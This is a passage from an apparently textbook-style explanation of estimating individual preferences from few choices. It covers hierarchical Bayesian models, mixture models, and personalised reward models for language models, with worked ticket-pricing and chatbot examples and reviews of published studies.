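Marta's record consists of purchases, so the formula for B does not apply exactly, but her estimate is still pulled toward the population mean. Suppose the value of the fast train minus the value of the slow one, at 20 euros for an hour, is normally distributed across customers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Marta's five fast tickets out of six gave an estimate of 1.61 without pooling. Combining them with the population distribution makes 0.83 the most probable value. Four fast tickets out of six would give 0.40 instead of 0.69. Six out of six, which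 has no finite estimate without pooling, would give 1.29.

A computer finds these values quickly because only one number is unknown. But with a million customers and three weights each, the model has more than three million unknowns, and the site needs the range of plausible values for each as well as the most probable one. The usual large-sample approximations are little help because, as Rossi and Allenby warn, they may need as many as 1,000 observations per parameter in choice models. Researchers instead use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, in which a computer moves randomly among possible sets of values for the unknowns, visiting each set in proportion to its probability.

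To fit a hierarchical model, the computer alternates between two steps, a method called *Gibbs sampling*. First, it holds μ and Σ fixed and draws new weights for each customer, using that customer's choices and the current population distribution. Then it holds all the weights fixed and draws new values of μ and Σ, treating the weights as data. Gibbs sampling suits hierarchical models because the computer can handle each customer separately once μ and Σ are fixed.

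There is no direct formula for drawing a customer's weights under a logistic choice model, so the computer uses a *Metropolis* step. It proposes a small random change and scores the old and new values by how well each fits the customer's choices multiplied by how well it fits the population. It always accepts a higher-scoring value, and accepts a lower-scoring one with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. For example, it would always accept a move from 0.5 to 1 for Marta's difference, because the score is 9 per cent higher at 1. It would accept a move from 1 to 2 only one time in four, because few customers have a difference as large as 2 and her single slow ticket would be less likely at that value.

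After many thousands of rounds, the recorded values show what is plausible for Marta. To predict her next purchase, the site calculates the probability that she buys a fast ticket under each recorded value and averages the results. Using a single best estimate instead leaves out the uncertainty, and Rossi and Allenby say that firms that do this overstate the profit they could make by targeting customers. They also warn that a chain that moves too slowly explores only a small region, which can make its answer look precise when it isn't. They advise trying the sampler on simulated data first.

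### What one trade-off reveals about another

If Σ records only how much people differ on each weight, then learning how Marta trades money against time changes nothing in the estimate of how much she minds changing trains. Covariances connect the two. If a and b are two values that are normal across the population with correlation ρ, then for someone whose a is known,

expected b = μ_b + ρ · (τ_b / τ_a) · (a − μ_a)

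and the standard deviation of b falls from τ_b to τ_b · √(1 − ρ²).

Suppose customers would pay an average of 30 euros to save an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and 12 euros for a direct connection, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the correlation between the two amounts is 0.6. If the site knew that an hour was worth 50 euros to Ines, it would expect her to pay 12 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 18 euros for a direct connection, even if it had never offered her one. This is a rough estimate, because the standard deviation would fall only from 5 euros to 4. It is even less certain if the site has only four answers from Ines about the hour. If those answers average 50 euros, shrinkage lowers the estimate for her hour to 40 euros, which lowers the estimate for a direct connection to 15.

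The site can estimate the correlation only from customers who have faced both trade-offs. Covariance therefore lets it use people with varied histories to learn about people with narrow ones. If no customer has had a chance to book a night train, the site can't estimate how the value of a bed on board correlates with other preferences.

The model uses known characteristics by letting each person's weights vary around Γzᵢ instead of a shared mean μ. Here zᵢ lists characteristics such as age or income, and Γ is a table of estimated effects. Suppose a quarter of the customers travel on business and would pay 36 euros on average to save an hour, while the rest would pay 28. For a new business customer, the site can start from 36 instead of the overall average of 30, which helps when it has no purchases to go on. But the difference between the two groups accounts for only 12 of the 100 units of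 variance among customers, while one answer about what an hour is worth removes 20 units, even with a noise level of 20 euros.

### Purchase histories against demographics

We need data to tell whether real characteristics are as weak as the invented one. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, estimated how much money each kind of information is worth. They fitted a hierarchical choice model to households' purchases and let the population mean depend on demographics. They then calculated how much a firm would gain by sending each household its own coupon, depending on how much it knew about the households.

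Targeting coupons with even fairly short purchase histories gave a net revenue gain 2.5 times the gain from sending everyone the same coupon. Using a single observed purchase gave a gain 50 per cent larger than the uniform coupon did. Demographics added little. The study's weakness is that the same model chose the coupons and predicted what they would earn, so any mistake about how households respond to prices affected both the choice and the prediction.

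*Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) removed that weakness. The researchers used 22 months of records from four supermarkets in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, in which 581 households bought mayonnaise 3,394 times, or about six times each. They fitted their models to the first 15 months and used each model to choose which households should get a discount from $4.79 to $3.00. They then evaluated each model on shopping trips in the last seven months when the household happened to face the price the model would have assigned. Discounts were available on about a fifth of trips, so they counted each discounted trip about five times to make up for the trips on which the prices did not match.

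| Policy | Information about each household | Profit per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| No coupon | None | $5.50 |
| Coupon for everyone | None | $6.45 |
| Pooled choice model | Five demographic variables | $5.74 |
| Pooled choice model | Fifteen demographic variables, summary of past purchases | $7.14 |
| Neural network | Fifteen demographic variables, summary of past purchases | $7.41 |
| Hierarchical model | Five demographic variables, all past choices | $7.53 |

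The pooled model gives the same weights to households with the same recorded characteristics. With demographics alone (income, family size, employment, retirement and single motherhood), it earned less than sending everyone a coupon. The hierarchical model earned 16.7 per cent more than sending everyone a coupon, and adding ten more demographic variables did not help. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5 dollars, too large to rank the hierarchical model above the neural network. The case for the hierarchical model is that it performed well without tuning and without anyone having to decide how to summarise a purchase history.

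The two studies agree that a household's purchase history is worth much more than its demographics. Smith and colleagues also found that a model's predictive accuracy was a poor guide to its profitability. The hierarchical model assigned an average probability of 0.929 to the choices households went on to make, and the pooled model with five demographic variables assigned 0.927, but the hierarchical model earned almost a third more. Households bought no mayonnaise on 96 per cent of trips, which any model can predict, while the profit depended on knowing which households would respond to a discount.

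### Moral weights from eight dilemmas

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the same kind of model to questions nearer to values than coupons, which concern taste and price. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where more than three million people had judged dilemmas about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed, and the visitor decides whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. A session has 13 dilemmas, which vary in who the potential victims are, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing on a red light.

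Kim and colleagues described the site's twenty kinds of character, and their circumstances, with 18 shared features, such as being old, female or a doctor, so that the model wouldn't have to learn separately about an old man and an old woman. A person's value for an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of those who survive. The difference between the two outcomes' values goes into the logistic formula, and each person's 18 weights come from a normal distribution for their group. The covariances in that distribution matter because moral concerns are correlated. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that places a high value on infants to place a high value on pregnant women too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

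For the test, they took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. They sampled between 4 and 128 people at a time, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones. Two gave everybody the same weights, one on the characters and the other on the 18 features. The third fitted each person's weights independently of everyone else's.

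The hierarchical model's predictions became steadily more accurate as the number of people grew, and the two models with shared weights also improved. Each person supplied eight answers regardless of group size, so these gains came entirely from other people's answers. The model with unconnected individuals did not improve, because it estimates each person's weights without using anyone else's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the model with shared feature weights to its individual weights, and its advantage over the model with unconnected individuals to what it learned from the group.

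Eight binary choices are far too few to determine 18 weights, so the model's estimate of one person's morals is mostly the group's average, adjusted in a few directions. The model can predict the ninth answer well and still be wrong about weights that the first eight dilemmas barely tested. The test dilemmas also came from the same website, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the weights would carry over to other kinds of moral questions.

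Response times offer a partial check on the model, because it never used them. Among 1,727 American visitors, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50 per cent, which suggests that they found those dilemmas harder.

More recent work has extended the approach to other kinds of value and data. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) tests whether people infer each other's values in this way. Participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the experimenters had fixed. A Bayesian model with a continuous range of preferences accounted for their predictions better than non-Bayesian models or models that sort the agents into types. The study then compared 526 candidate formulas for how people choose and how they predict others' choices. It used the best one to estimate how social preferences, such as concern for what other people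 receive, are distributed in the population. Such an estimate could serve as the starting guess for someone new.

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) represents each person's preferences as a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of options unranked, instead of using numerical scores. The model pulls each person's order towards a central one. This suits people who have no settled preference between some of the options. A weighted sum would have to score one option higher or score both exactly the same.

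### When the population is not bell-shaped

All the calculations with the formula for B assume that the population is normally distributed, and with short histories this assumption strongly affects the estimates. A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme people are almost impossible under it. Someone whose four answers average 100 euros an hour gets an estimate of 65, because the formula halves every distance from 30, however large. An average that far out is more likely to reflect an unusual customer than noise, and a distribution with fatter tails would leave it nearly unchanged.

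A normal distribution also has a single peak. Suppose 80 per cent of customers would pay 30 euros to save an hour and 20 per cent would pay 70. A normal distribution fitted to them has a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 16, so the site's first guess about every new customer is a value that nobody holds. If a customer's four answers average 70 euros, the model estimates her value at 61. With the correct two-peaked distribution, it would assign a probability of more than 99 per cent to her value being 70.

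The normal distribution can get the direction of a preference wrong. If the weight people place on saving a euro has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the model implies that about one customer in twenty would rather pay more. Analysts can rule this out with a distribution that allows only positive weights, such as the log-normal. Rossi and Allenby point out that the log-normal also rules out people who do not care about price at all.

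Their main remedy is a mixture of several normal distributions, which can have several peaks and fat tails and can approximate almost any shape. They also describe a check on the plain normal model, in which the analyst compares the estimates for actual households with what the fitted model implies for a household picked at random. A clear mismatch suggests that the shape is wrong. Both the remedy and the check are weaker when people have made few choices, because the normal assumption has already pulled their estimates together and may have hidden a second peak. When Smith and colleagues tried a mixture of five normal distributions for mayonnaise, it earned 7.38 dollars per 100 customers, less than the 7.53 earned with a single one. That is reassuring about price sensitivity in one product category, but moral and political values could well be different, because people may divide into camps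 on them.

### When a new person comes from somewhere else

The model also assumes that a new person comes from the population that supplied the data. Smith and colleagues kept only households that shopped every month and bought mayonnaise at least three times, so their fitted population may not describe occasional shoppers. The Moral Machine's respondents chose to visit a website about self-driving cars. Kim and colleagues treated each random sample of these respondents as one group, although their model could give each country or culture its own average.

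Adding country as a characteristic helps only when the data include people from that country. A first guess could also come from a language model's general knowledge, which researchers have compared with hierarchical Bayes on seven choice datasets.

The assumption can fail for an existing customer too. Rossi and Allenby cite evidence that people's brand preferences change with the circumstances in which they will use the product, and conclude that a person may be too large a unit for the model. If Marta travels for work on Mondays and with her children on Saturdays, one set of weights will describe neither trip well, and a history of only her Monday trips will not predict her Saturday choices well.

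Suppose the ticket site opens in a country where people would pay only 15 euros on average to save an hour. A typical customer there gives four answers that average 15, and the model, whose population average is still 30, estimates her value at 22.50. After thirty-six answers with the same average, the estimate falls to 16.50. Her first four answers would not alert the site to the problem, because their average is only about one standard deviation below the model's prediction for a new customer. Across a hundred such customers, the average would be more than ten standard deviations too low, which would show the site that it was using the wrong population.

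## Grouping people into types or placing them on shared dimensions

When customers fall into distinct groups, a *mixture model* can replace the single bell curve. It divides the population into a few *types*, and everyone of the same type shares one value model. Other methods place each person on a few dimensions learned from everybody's choices, so people can differ by degrees. Either way, the system has less to learn about a new person, because it only has to estimate their type or a short list of weights.

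### Learning the types

To fit a mixture, the ticket site has to estimate each customer's type and each type's value model, and each estimate depends on the other. *Expectation-maximisation* starts with a guess at the value models, uses them to work out which type each customer probably is, then refits the value models based on those results, and repeats these two steps.

The first step calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type:

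P(type k | history of person i) = πₖLᵢₖ / (π₁Lᵢ₁ + π₂Lᵢ₂ + …)

Here πₖ is the share of the population in type k, and Lᵢₖ is the probability of all of person i's choices under type k's value model. The second step refits each type's value model to everyone's choices, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type. The average of those probabilities becomes the type's new share. The computer repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

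Suppose ten customers have each made five purchases at 20 euros an hour. Six bought the fast ticket four times, and the other four bought it once. The site's initial guess is that half its customers are hurried and choose the fast train with probability 0.6, while the rest are thrifty and choose it with probability 0.4. For someone with four fast tickets out of five, the odds of being hurried are (0.6/0.4)⁴ × (0.4/0.6) = 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77 per cent. Refitting raises the hurried type's probability of choosing the fast train to 0.70, because customers who bought it often get more weight in that type's estimate.

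| Round | Share hurried | Chance of fast ticket if hurried | Chance of fast ticket if thrifty | Chance that a customer with four fast tickets is hurried | Chance that a customer with one is hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 55% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 87% | 11% |
| 2 | 57% | 0.75 | 0.31 | 94% | 5% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.78 | 0.25 | 98% | 3% |
| Settled | 60% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 99% | 3% |

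The earlier calculation with hurried and thrifty customers held each type's behaviour fixed and re-estimated only the types' shares, but here the site estimates the behaviour too. In this example, each type's value model is a single number, the difference in value between the trains. With several features, the site fits a logistic regression for each type in the second step.

No round makes the fit worse, but the result depends on the starting guess. If both types started with a probability of 0.5, every customer would be equally likely to belong to either. The refit would give both types a probability of 0.56, and they would stay identical in every later round. Analysts therefore usually try several starting guesses.

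### Placing a new person in a type

Once the site has fitted the types, it can classify a new person with the first step alone. Suppose a chatbot company finds that 80 per cent of its users are type A, who choose a short answer over a long one with probability 0.7. The other 20 per cent are type B, who choose the short answer with probability 0.3. Before a new user has chosen anything, the odds that she is type B are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each long answer she chooses multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and each short answer divides them by 2.33.

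| Choices so far | Probability of type B | Predicted chance that she picks a short answer next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 62% |
| One long answer | 37% | 55% |
| Two long answers | 58% | 47% |
| Three long answers | 76% | 40% |

In ten choices, a type B user picks on average seven long answers and three short ones. That is a surplus of four long answers, or 0.4 per choice. The odds that she is type B become even when the surplus reaches ln 4 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.64, which takes a typical type B user about four choices.

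Some users take longer to identify because of chance. After four choices, the model would put the probability of type B above 50 per cent for 65 per cent of type B users and 8 per cent of type A users. Since type A is four times as common, about a third of the users labelled type B at that point would really be type A. A rarer type takes longer to detect. If type B made up 2 per cent of users, three long answers would raise its probability to only 21 per cent, and a typical type B user would need 11 or 12 choices to reach 50 per cent.

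### How many types, and how small

The best a single value model can do for these chatbot users is to give everyone a 62 per cent chance of choosing the short answer. That leaves 0.96 bits of uncertainty in each choice, which knowing each user's type would reduce to 0.88 bits. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, proved a general version of this result. When people belong to groups with different value models, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no added flexibility can remove, and the proven minimum for this error rises as the groups' choice probabilities move further apart. But a mixture model also predicts 62 per cent for a user it has no data on, and on a single pair of answers it does better than the single model only once it has evidence of the user's type.

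MiCRo fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to comparisons of chatbot answers. One test used a dataset that pairs each comparison with a criterion, such as clarity or humour. A single value model trained on all the criteria learned a compromise between them, and it picked the right answer in 47 per cent of the clarity comparisons, no better than guessing. Of MiCRo's ten value models, one was right in every clarity comparison and another in 9 per cent of them.

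In MiCRo, the probability of each type depends on the user's question, so the types are not groups of people. The same person could count as one type when asking about code and another when asking for a poem. To adapt the system to a user, Shen and colleagues add a written description of what the user wants, such as instructions that are easy to follow. They use 50 labelled examples per criterion to train a small network to choose the value models that suit each description. A new user supplies a description instead of a history, which works only if people can say what they want.

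The analyst has to choose the number of types. When MiCRo had too few value models, they blended different preferences and became less accurate. Extra models did little harm to the rest because the extras received low weights, but the network then needed more labelled examples to learn which models to use. Shen and colleagues suggest merging value models whose predictions are highly correlated.

A large type can absorb a small one, since a value model that fits most of the data also receives most of the next round's data. To prevent this, MiCRo uses a penalty that favours spreading the weight evenly over the value models for every question. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that this penalty can defeat the purpose of having types. On a dataset of Reddit-style questions about academic subjects, professional matters, cooking and fiction, MiCRo gave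 its five value models almost exactly equal weight on every question, and the value models' judgements had an average correlation of 0.53.

Wang and colleagues kept the same architecture but changed the penalties to encourage the system to concentrate the weight on a few value models for each question, use all of them about equally across questions, and keep their judgements uncorrelated. The correlation between judgements fell to 0.01, and the value models specialised in all four subject areas without seeing any subject labels. Overall accuracy was 70.2 per cent, compared with 72.6 for MiCRo. In a separate test of adapting to new preferences from 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, against 9.6 for the same architecture without the penalties. Clearly distinct types seem to be easier to recombine for someone new, even if they are somewhat less accurate at first.

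*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups the users themselves. Its method, PREC, is meant for products such as powered exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices. A company could validate three control policies but not one for each customer, so it sets the number of user types according to how many policies it can test. Having few types also makes it easier to look for harmful ones. Shen and colleagues suggest checking each of MiCRo's value models on safety data and disabling any that favour dangerous answers.

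PREC's users rate short clips of movement as good or bad. The system first trains a network on the movements alone to predict what happens next, so that mistakes in the ratings cannot affect how it represents movement. It then runs a version of expectation-maximisation that assigns each user to their most probable type. When the system refits a type, it also includes users assigned to other types, at 5 per cent of the weight it gives the type's own members. This *leak* keeps a type with few members from fitting their rating mistakes too closely.

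If two of 30 users belong to a type and each of the other 28 counts as 5 per cent of a member, those 28 together count as 1.4 members, which steadies the estimate of the type's values. With the same weight in a population of 30,000, the outsiders to a type of 100 people would count as 1,495 members, and the type's value model would mostly reflect their preferences. A safeguard that works for 30 users could therefore obscure a minority's values in a large population unless the designer reduces the weight given to outsiders.

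Kim and colleagues tested PREC on 30 simulated users who each rated 50 clips, and measured how well separated the resulting groups were on a scale from −1 to 1. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54. The best alternative estimated each user's weights separately and then grouped the estimates. It scored 0.27, even though it had access to the features that determined the ratings. PREC's advantage was smaller with two groups, which required less fine distinctions, and the scores were 0.64 and 0.62. Grouping people while fitting the value models helps because 50 noisy ratings are a poor basis for estimating each person separately.

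### People who fit no type

PREC's simulated users could give three qualities, such as a steady posture and a regular gait, any relative weights, so they did not form a fixed number of distinct groups. Many real populations are probably similar. In such a population, each type covers a range of people, and its value model will fit those at the edge of the range poorly.

More data can make the model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a chatbot user chooses the short answer 55 per cent of the time. Neither type describes her, but type A comes closer. After 100 choices, 55 of them for the short answer, the model assigns a probability of more than 99.99 per cent to her being type A and predicts that she will choose the short answer 70 per cent of the time. A hierarchical model with a continuous population distribution would predict a figure near 55 per cent, because her own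 choices would by then outweigh the population data.

A mixture can also serve only as a starting guess. Puech and colleagues built a tutoring system that starts each new student from a mixture learned in earlier sessions, but it does not require students to form separate groups. On simulated students, the system achieved 54 to 57 per cent of the improvement possible with a linear value model chosen for each student in hindsight.

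### Placing people on shared dimensions

Instead of assigning people to types, a system can describe everyone with the same features and give each person their own weights:

r(u, y) = w₁(u) · φ₁(y) + w₂(u) · φ₂(y) + … + w_K(u) · φ_K(y)

Here r(u, y) is how much user u values answer y, each φ is a feature of the answer, and each w is the user's weight on that feature. Marta's value model has the same form, with price and hours as its features. But this system learns its features from everybody's choices, so only the weights differ from user to user.

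Shared features greatly reduce the data needed. A table of how a million users value 1,000 answers has a billion entries. With five features, the system can fill in the table from 5,000 feature scores and five million weights. Mathematicians call a table with this structure *low-rank*. In language-model systems, a neural network calculates the features from the text, so the system can also score answers that nobody has rated.

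*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes two earlier low-rank methods, LoRe and PReF (both 2025). Both learn the features and the training users' weights from those users' comparisons. They then fit a new user's weights to a few comparisons from that person.

A mixture is the special case in which each person has a weight of one on a single feature and zero on the rest. Each feature is then the complete value model of one type. Suppose a short answer scores 2 on the first feature and 0 on the second, while a long answer scores 0 and 1. A person of the first type chooses the short answer 88 per cent of the time, and a person of the second type chooses it 27 per cent of the time.

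Someone who gives each feature a weight of one half values the short answer at 1 and the long one at 0.5, so she chooses the short one 62 per cent of the time. If she were instead equally likely to belong to either type, the probability of her choosing it would be the average of 88 and 27 per cent, or 57 per cent. As choices accumulate, the mixture model assigns more and more probability to one type, whereas the person with mixed weights keeps choosing short answers 62 per cent of the time.

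### What a new person has to supply

The simplest procedure is to freeze the features and fit only the new person's weights. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn the features from comparisons labelled with an anonymous identifier for each rater. A new user then compares a few pairs of answers, and the system fits that user's weights by logistic regression. This can work even for people whose preferences were absent from the training data, as long as some combination of the learned features describes what they want.

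Barreto and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gap between a model's error in training and its error in the whole population. The limit falls to zero as the number of raters grows, but not if the same raters only supply more comparisons, because those raters may not be typical. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each one comes from a different rater. But a single comparison reveals almost nothing about a rater's own weights, which the system must estimate together with the features. The result supports recruiting many raters, but it does not show that one comparison from each is enough.

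Other methods train a second network, called an *encoder*, to estimate a person's preferences from their comparisons. In VPL, a 2024 method, the encoder estimates a probability distribution over positions in a space of possible preferences, and the reward model receives a position as an extra input. During training, the *variational* part of VPL keeps these distributions close to a common starting distribution. With few comparisons per person, the encoder may produce nearly the same distribution for everyone, and the reward model then learns to ignore the position. Kim and colleagues adapted VPL to their robot simulations and concluded that there were too few ratings to determine each user's position.

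*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* introduces VRF, a method that uses an encoder to calculate a person's weights on shared features. The encoder turns each of the person's comparisons into a normal distribution, then combines these distributions, weighting each by its precision. Partial pooling combines a person's own answers with the population mean in the same way. Each shared feature also has a distribution in the same space, and the features whose distributions are closest to the person's get the most weight. VRF can calculate a new user's weights from a few comparisons without refitting.

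The combined variance depends on how precise the separate estimates are, but not on whether they agree, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions make the encoder as confident as two that point the same way. VRF does predict more cautiously when a person's weight is spread over features that disagree. With half the weight on each of the two features above, it predicts the short answer 59 per cent of the time instead of 62. But it makes the same correction for someone who truly values both features equally as for someone whose taste is unclear.

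*Meta-learning* trains the starting point from which the system adjusts a person's weights. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each training user's comparisons into two sets. An inner loop starts from a common set of weights and takes a few small steps to fit the first set. An outer loop then tests the adjusted weights on the second set and updates the common starting weights and the features so that the same few steps work better next time.

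Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and a new user chooses the long answer over the short one. With a step size of 0.1, one inner step changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.56, which lowers the predicted chance that the user will choose a short answer from 62 to 55 per cent. The starting weights act roughly like a population mean, and taking only a few steps limits how far a short history can move a user's weights away from it. As with reward features, a new user supplies a few comparisons, but this system was trained to learn from so few.

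Cai and colleagues also give extra weight in the outer loop to users whose second set the adjusted model predicts badly. This discourages the system from learning a starting point that suits only the majority. But the size of the error does not indicate whether a user is hard to predict because they have unusual values or because they choose inconsistently.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a new person's position from those of similar users. In one test, each of 10,000 constructed users judged eight pairs of answers out of 25,993. Two users chosen at random would share a pair only about once in 400 cases, so comparing their records directly would rarely work. CoPL instead links users to the answers they judged and passes information along chains of these links. Two people who never judged the same pair can still affect each other's positions through a third person who judged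 pairs in common with each of them.

For a new user, the system finds existing users who favoured some of the same answers and averages their positions, giving the most weight to those whose predicted preferences best match the new user's choices. This requires no refitting, but the average cannot lie outside the range of existing positions. Someone who cares more about honesty than any existing user would therefore get an estimate that is too moderate, however many comparisons they made.

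### Why learned types and dimensions have no natural names

The numbering of the types in a mixture is arbitrary. If we swap the numbers of the hurried and thrifty customers, along with their shares and value models, every prediction stays the same. Ten types can be numbered in about 3.6 million ways. Arbitrary numbering causes errors when someone combines several fits without matching the types first. If the numbers swap between two fits, averaging the hurried customers' 0.79 with the thrifty customers' 0.21 gives both types a probability of 0.50, which is wrong for both.

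Shared dimensions leave more room for choice. We can replace two features with their sum and their difference, provided that we change the weights to match:

φ₁′ = φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₂′ = φ₁ − φ₂

w₁′ = (w₁ + w₂)/2 and w₂′ = (w₁ − w₂)/2

Suppose an analyst scores answers on two features, which she labels helpfulness and honesty. One answer scores 2 and 0, and another scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 3 and 1 values the answers at 6 and 1. If the analyst instead uses the sum of the two features and their difference (helpfulness minus honesty), the answers score (2, 2) and (1, −1). With weights of 2 and 1, the user still values them at 6 and 1. The first description suggests that the user cares three times as much about helpfulness as about honesty, while the second suggests that the user cares mostly about overall quality and somewhat about helpfulness over honesty. The user's choices can't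 favour either description, because both give every answer the same value.

This change rotates, reflects and rescales the axes. Any other invertible change to the features also works if the weights change to compensate. The formula that Cai and colleagues use does not restrict the weights, so it allows all of these descriptions. The problem does not arise for Marta's price and hours or for the features in the Moral Machine study, because researchers chose those features before fitting the weights.

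VRF requires the weights to be positive and add up to one, which rules out many alternative sets of features but not all. Suppose everyone's weight on the first of two features is between 0.25 and 0.75. We can replace the two features with the value models of someone at 0.75 and someone at 0.25. The new weights still meet the requirements, and the predictions are the same. But the person at 0.75, who was a blend of the two original features, now has all her weight on one new feature. We therefore cannot always tell from the data whether someone is a pure type or a mixture of types.

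An analyst who wants to call a learned dimension "honesty" therefore needs evidence beyond accurate predictions. Wang and colleagues propose three tests for the parts of a mixture:

- The questions on which the system gives a part most weight should have something recognisable in common.
- The part should outperform the others on those questions, and changing its weight should change the system's preferences in the expected way.
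- Combining the parts in new proportions should produce preferences that the model did not learn in training.

In their main test, the version with the new penalties met the first standard fairly well. For each value model, they took the 50 questions on which it had the most weight, and on average 85 per cent belonged to the subject area they had assigned to it, compared with 50 per cent for MiCRo. It also beat the average value model in that area by 5.6 points. But the areas were subjects such as cooking and fiction, and a value model that specialises in cooking questions does not represent a value that people hold. We may therefore learn little about anyone's values from a part's name, even if the part passes the tests.

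### When the data can identify a mixture

Swapping labels is harmless if it is the only ambiguity, because each type's value model stays the same. The ambiguity is worse when two mixtures with different value models predict exactly the same choices. Suppose the site knows only how often the whole population picks each option from various menus. With two options, it observes one probability, which is too little to determine the preferences of two types. With three options, the menus of two give three probabilities. If we know the share of each type, two multinomial logit models for three options have four unknowns, two for each type. The menu with all three options adds two more probabilities, for a total of five.

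Having enough numbers often gives a unique answer, but does not guarantee one. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, describes an earlier proof that if two types are equally common and there are at least three options, the full set of menu probabilities determines both value models, apart from their labels. With unequal shares, two different pairs of value models can fit the same probabilities for three options. Tang proved that value models drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing such a case. He conjectures that no such cases exist with four options.

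His method for estimating the value models assumes that the share of each type is known. It also needs large menus, and the number of choices it requires grows with the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options requires about eight times as many choices. When the types are equally common, menus of two and three options are enough, and the number of samples needed does not grow this way.

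Several choices from the same person help because they show which choices go together. Suppose each chatbot user chooses twice between a short and a long answer. With the original types, 41 per cent of users pick the short answer twice, 42 per cent pick it once and 17 per cent never pick it. A population split equally between people who pick it with probability 0.78 and people who pick it with probability 0.46 would produce the same percentages. The company could not tell from two choices per user which population it has, however many users it observed.

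A third choice from each user would, in principle, resolve the ambiguity. In the original population, 28.0 per cent of users would pick the short answer all three times, compared with 28.6 per cent in the alternative. The difference would exceed twice its standard error only with more than 20,000 users.

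## Language models as a source of guesses about a person

The methods described so far all start from other people's choices of the same kind. A company opening a ticket site has no such records, but it can use a language model trained on text about what travellers pay to save time. The language model can supply the starting guess for a choice model. It can also infer a person's values from a few of their own choices, or answer new questions in the person's role. A language model that predicts only what most people want will often be right about one person too, so its accuracy has to be compared with that of the group average.

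### Asking for the starting guess

A language model has little basis for estimating Marta's weights directly, because people don't write about travel in units of value per hour. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), Arcanjo, Li and Stein ask for amounts of money instead. They give the language model a description of the choice and, optionally, a short profile of the person, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class, earns 50,000 to 100,000 Swiss francs a year and pays her own fare. The model estimates how many francs the person would pay to save an hour, and how much extra they would pay to use one kind of transport rather than another that took the same time.

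A fixed formula turns these amounts into weights. It scales the weight on price so that a price difference of one standard deviation changes an option's value by one unit. If ticket prices have a standard deviation of 20 euros and the language model's estimate is 30 euros an hour, the weights are −1/20 = −0.05 per euro and −0.05 × 30 = −1.5 per hour, the same as Marta's. The language model determines only the ratio between the weights. This scaling convention sets their overall size, which represents how consistently she chooses the better option.

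These weights become the mean of a normal distribution, which Bayes' rule updates as the person makes choices, as in a hierarchical model. But the mean does not come from other people's choices, and the distribution gives every weight the same variance and treats the weights as uncorrelated.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, using Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. Only the London dataset recorded real behaviour, and the others asked people to choose between hypothetical options. The researchers set aside 100 people from each dataset and predicted their choices before the system had seen any of those choices. The uninformed prior centred every weight on zero. The hierarchical model learned from the 284 to 1,204 other people in each dataset.

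| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and profile | Hierarchical model with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity trips | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric cars, US | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
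| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

With a profile, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed prior. The 40-point gain, on London trips, slightly overstates the improvement because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. The hierarchical model was the most accurate on every dataset, although its lead on the beer dataset could be due to chance.

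Averaged over the seven datasets, the task description alone raised accuracy by 16 points, and adding the profile raised it by less than three more. The profile helped on Swiss trips, London trips and beer. Accuracy was lower with it on the other four datasets, although only the drop on credit cards was statistically significant. The profiles may have contained little useful information, since they barely helped the hierarchical model either, except on London trips and beer.

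The datasets are public and several are more than ten years old, so the language model may have seen published results from them in training. It might do worse on a product that nobody has studied.

### How many surveyed people the guess is worth

To measure how useful the language model's prior was, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model to surveys of increasing size and found the size at which it began to outperform the prior. They compared the two on accuracy and on *log-loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the option the person chose. Confident mistakes increase log-loss the most. A prediction adds 0.69 to the total before averaging if it gave the chosen option a probability of 50 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent.

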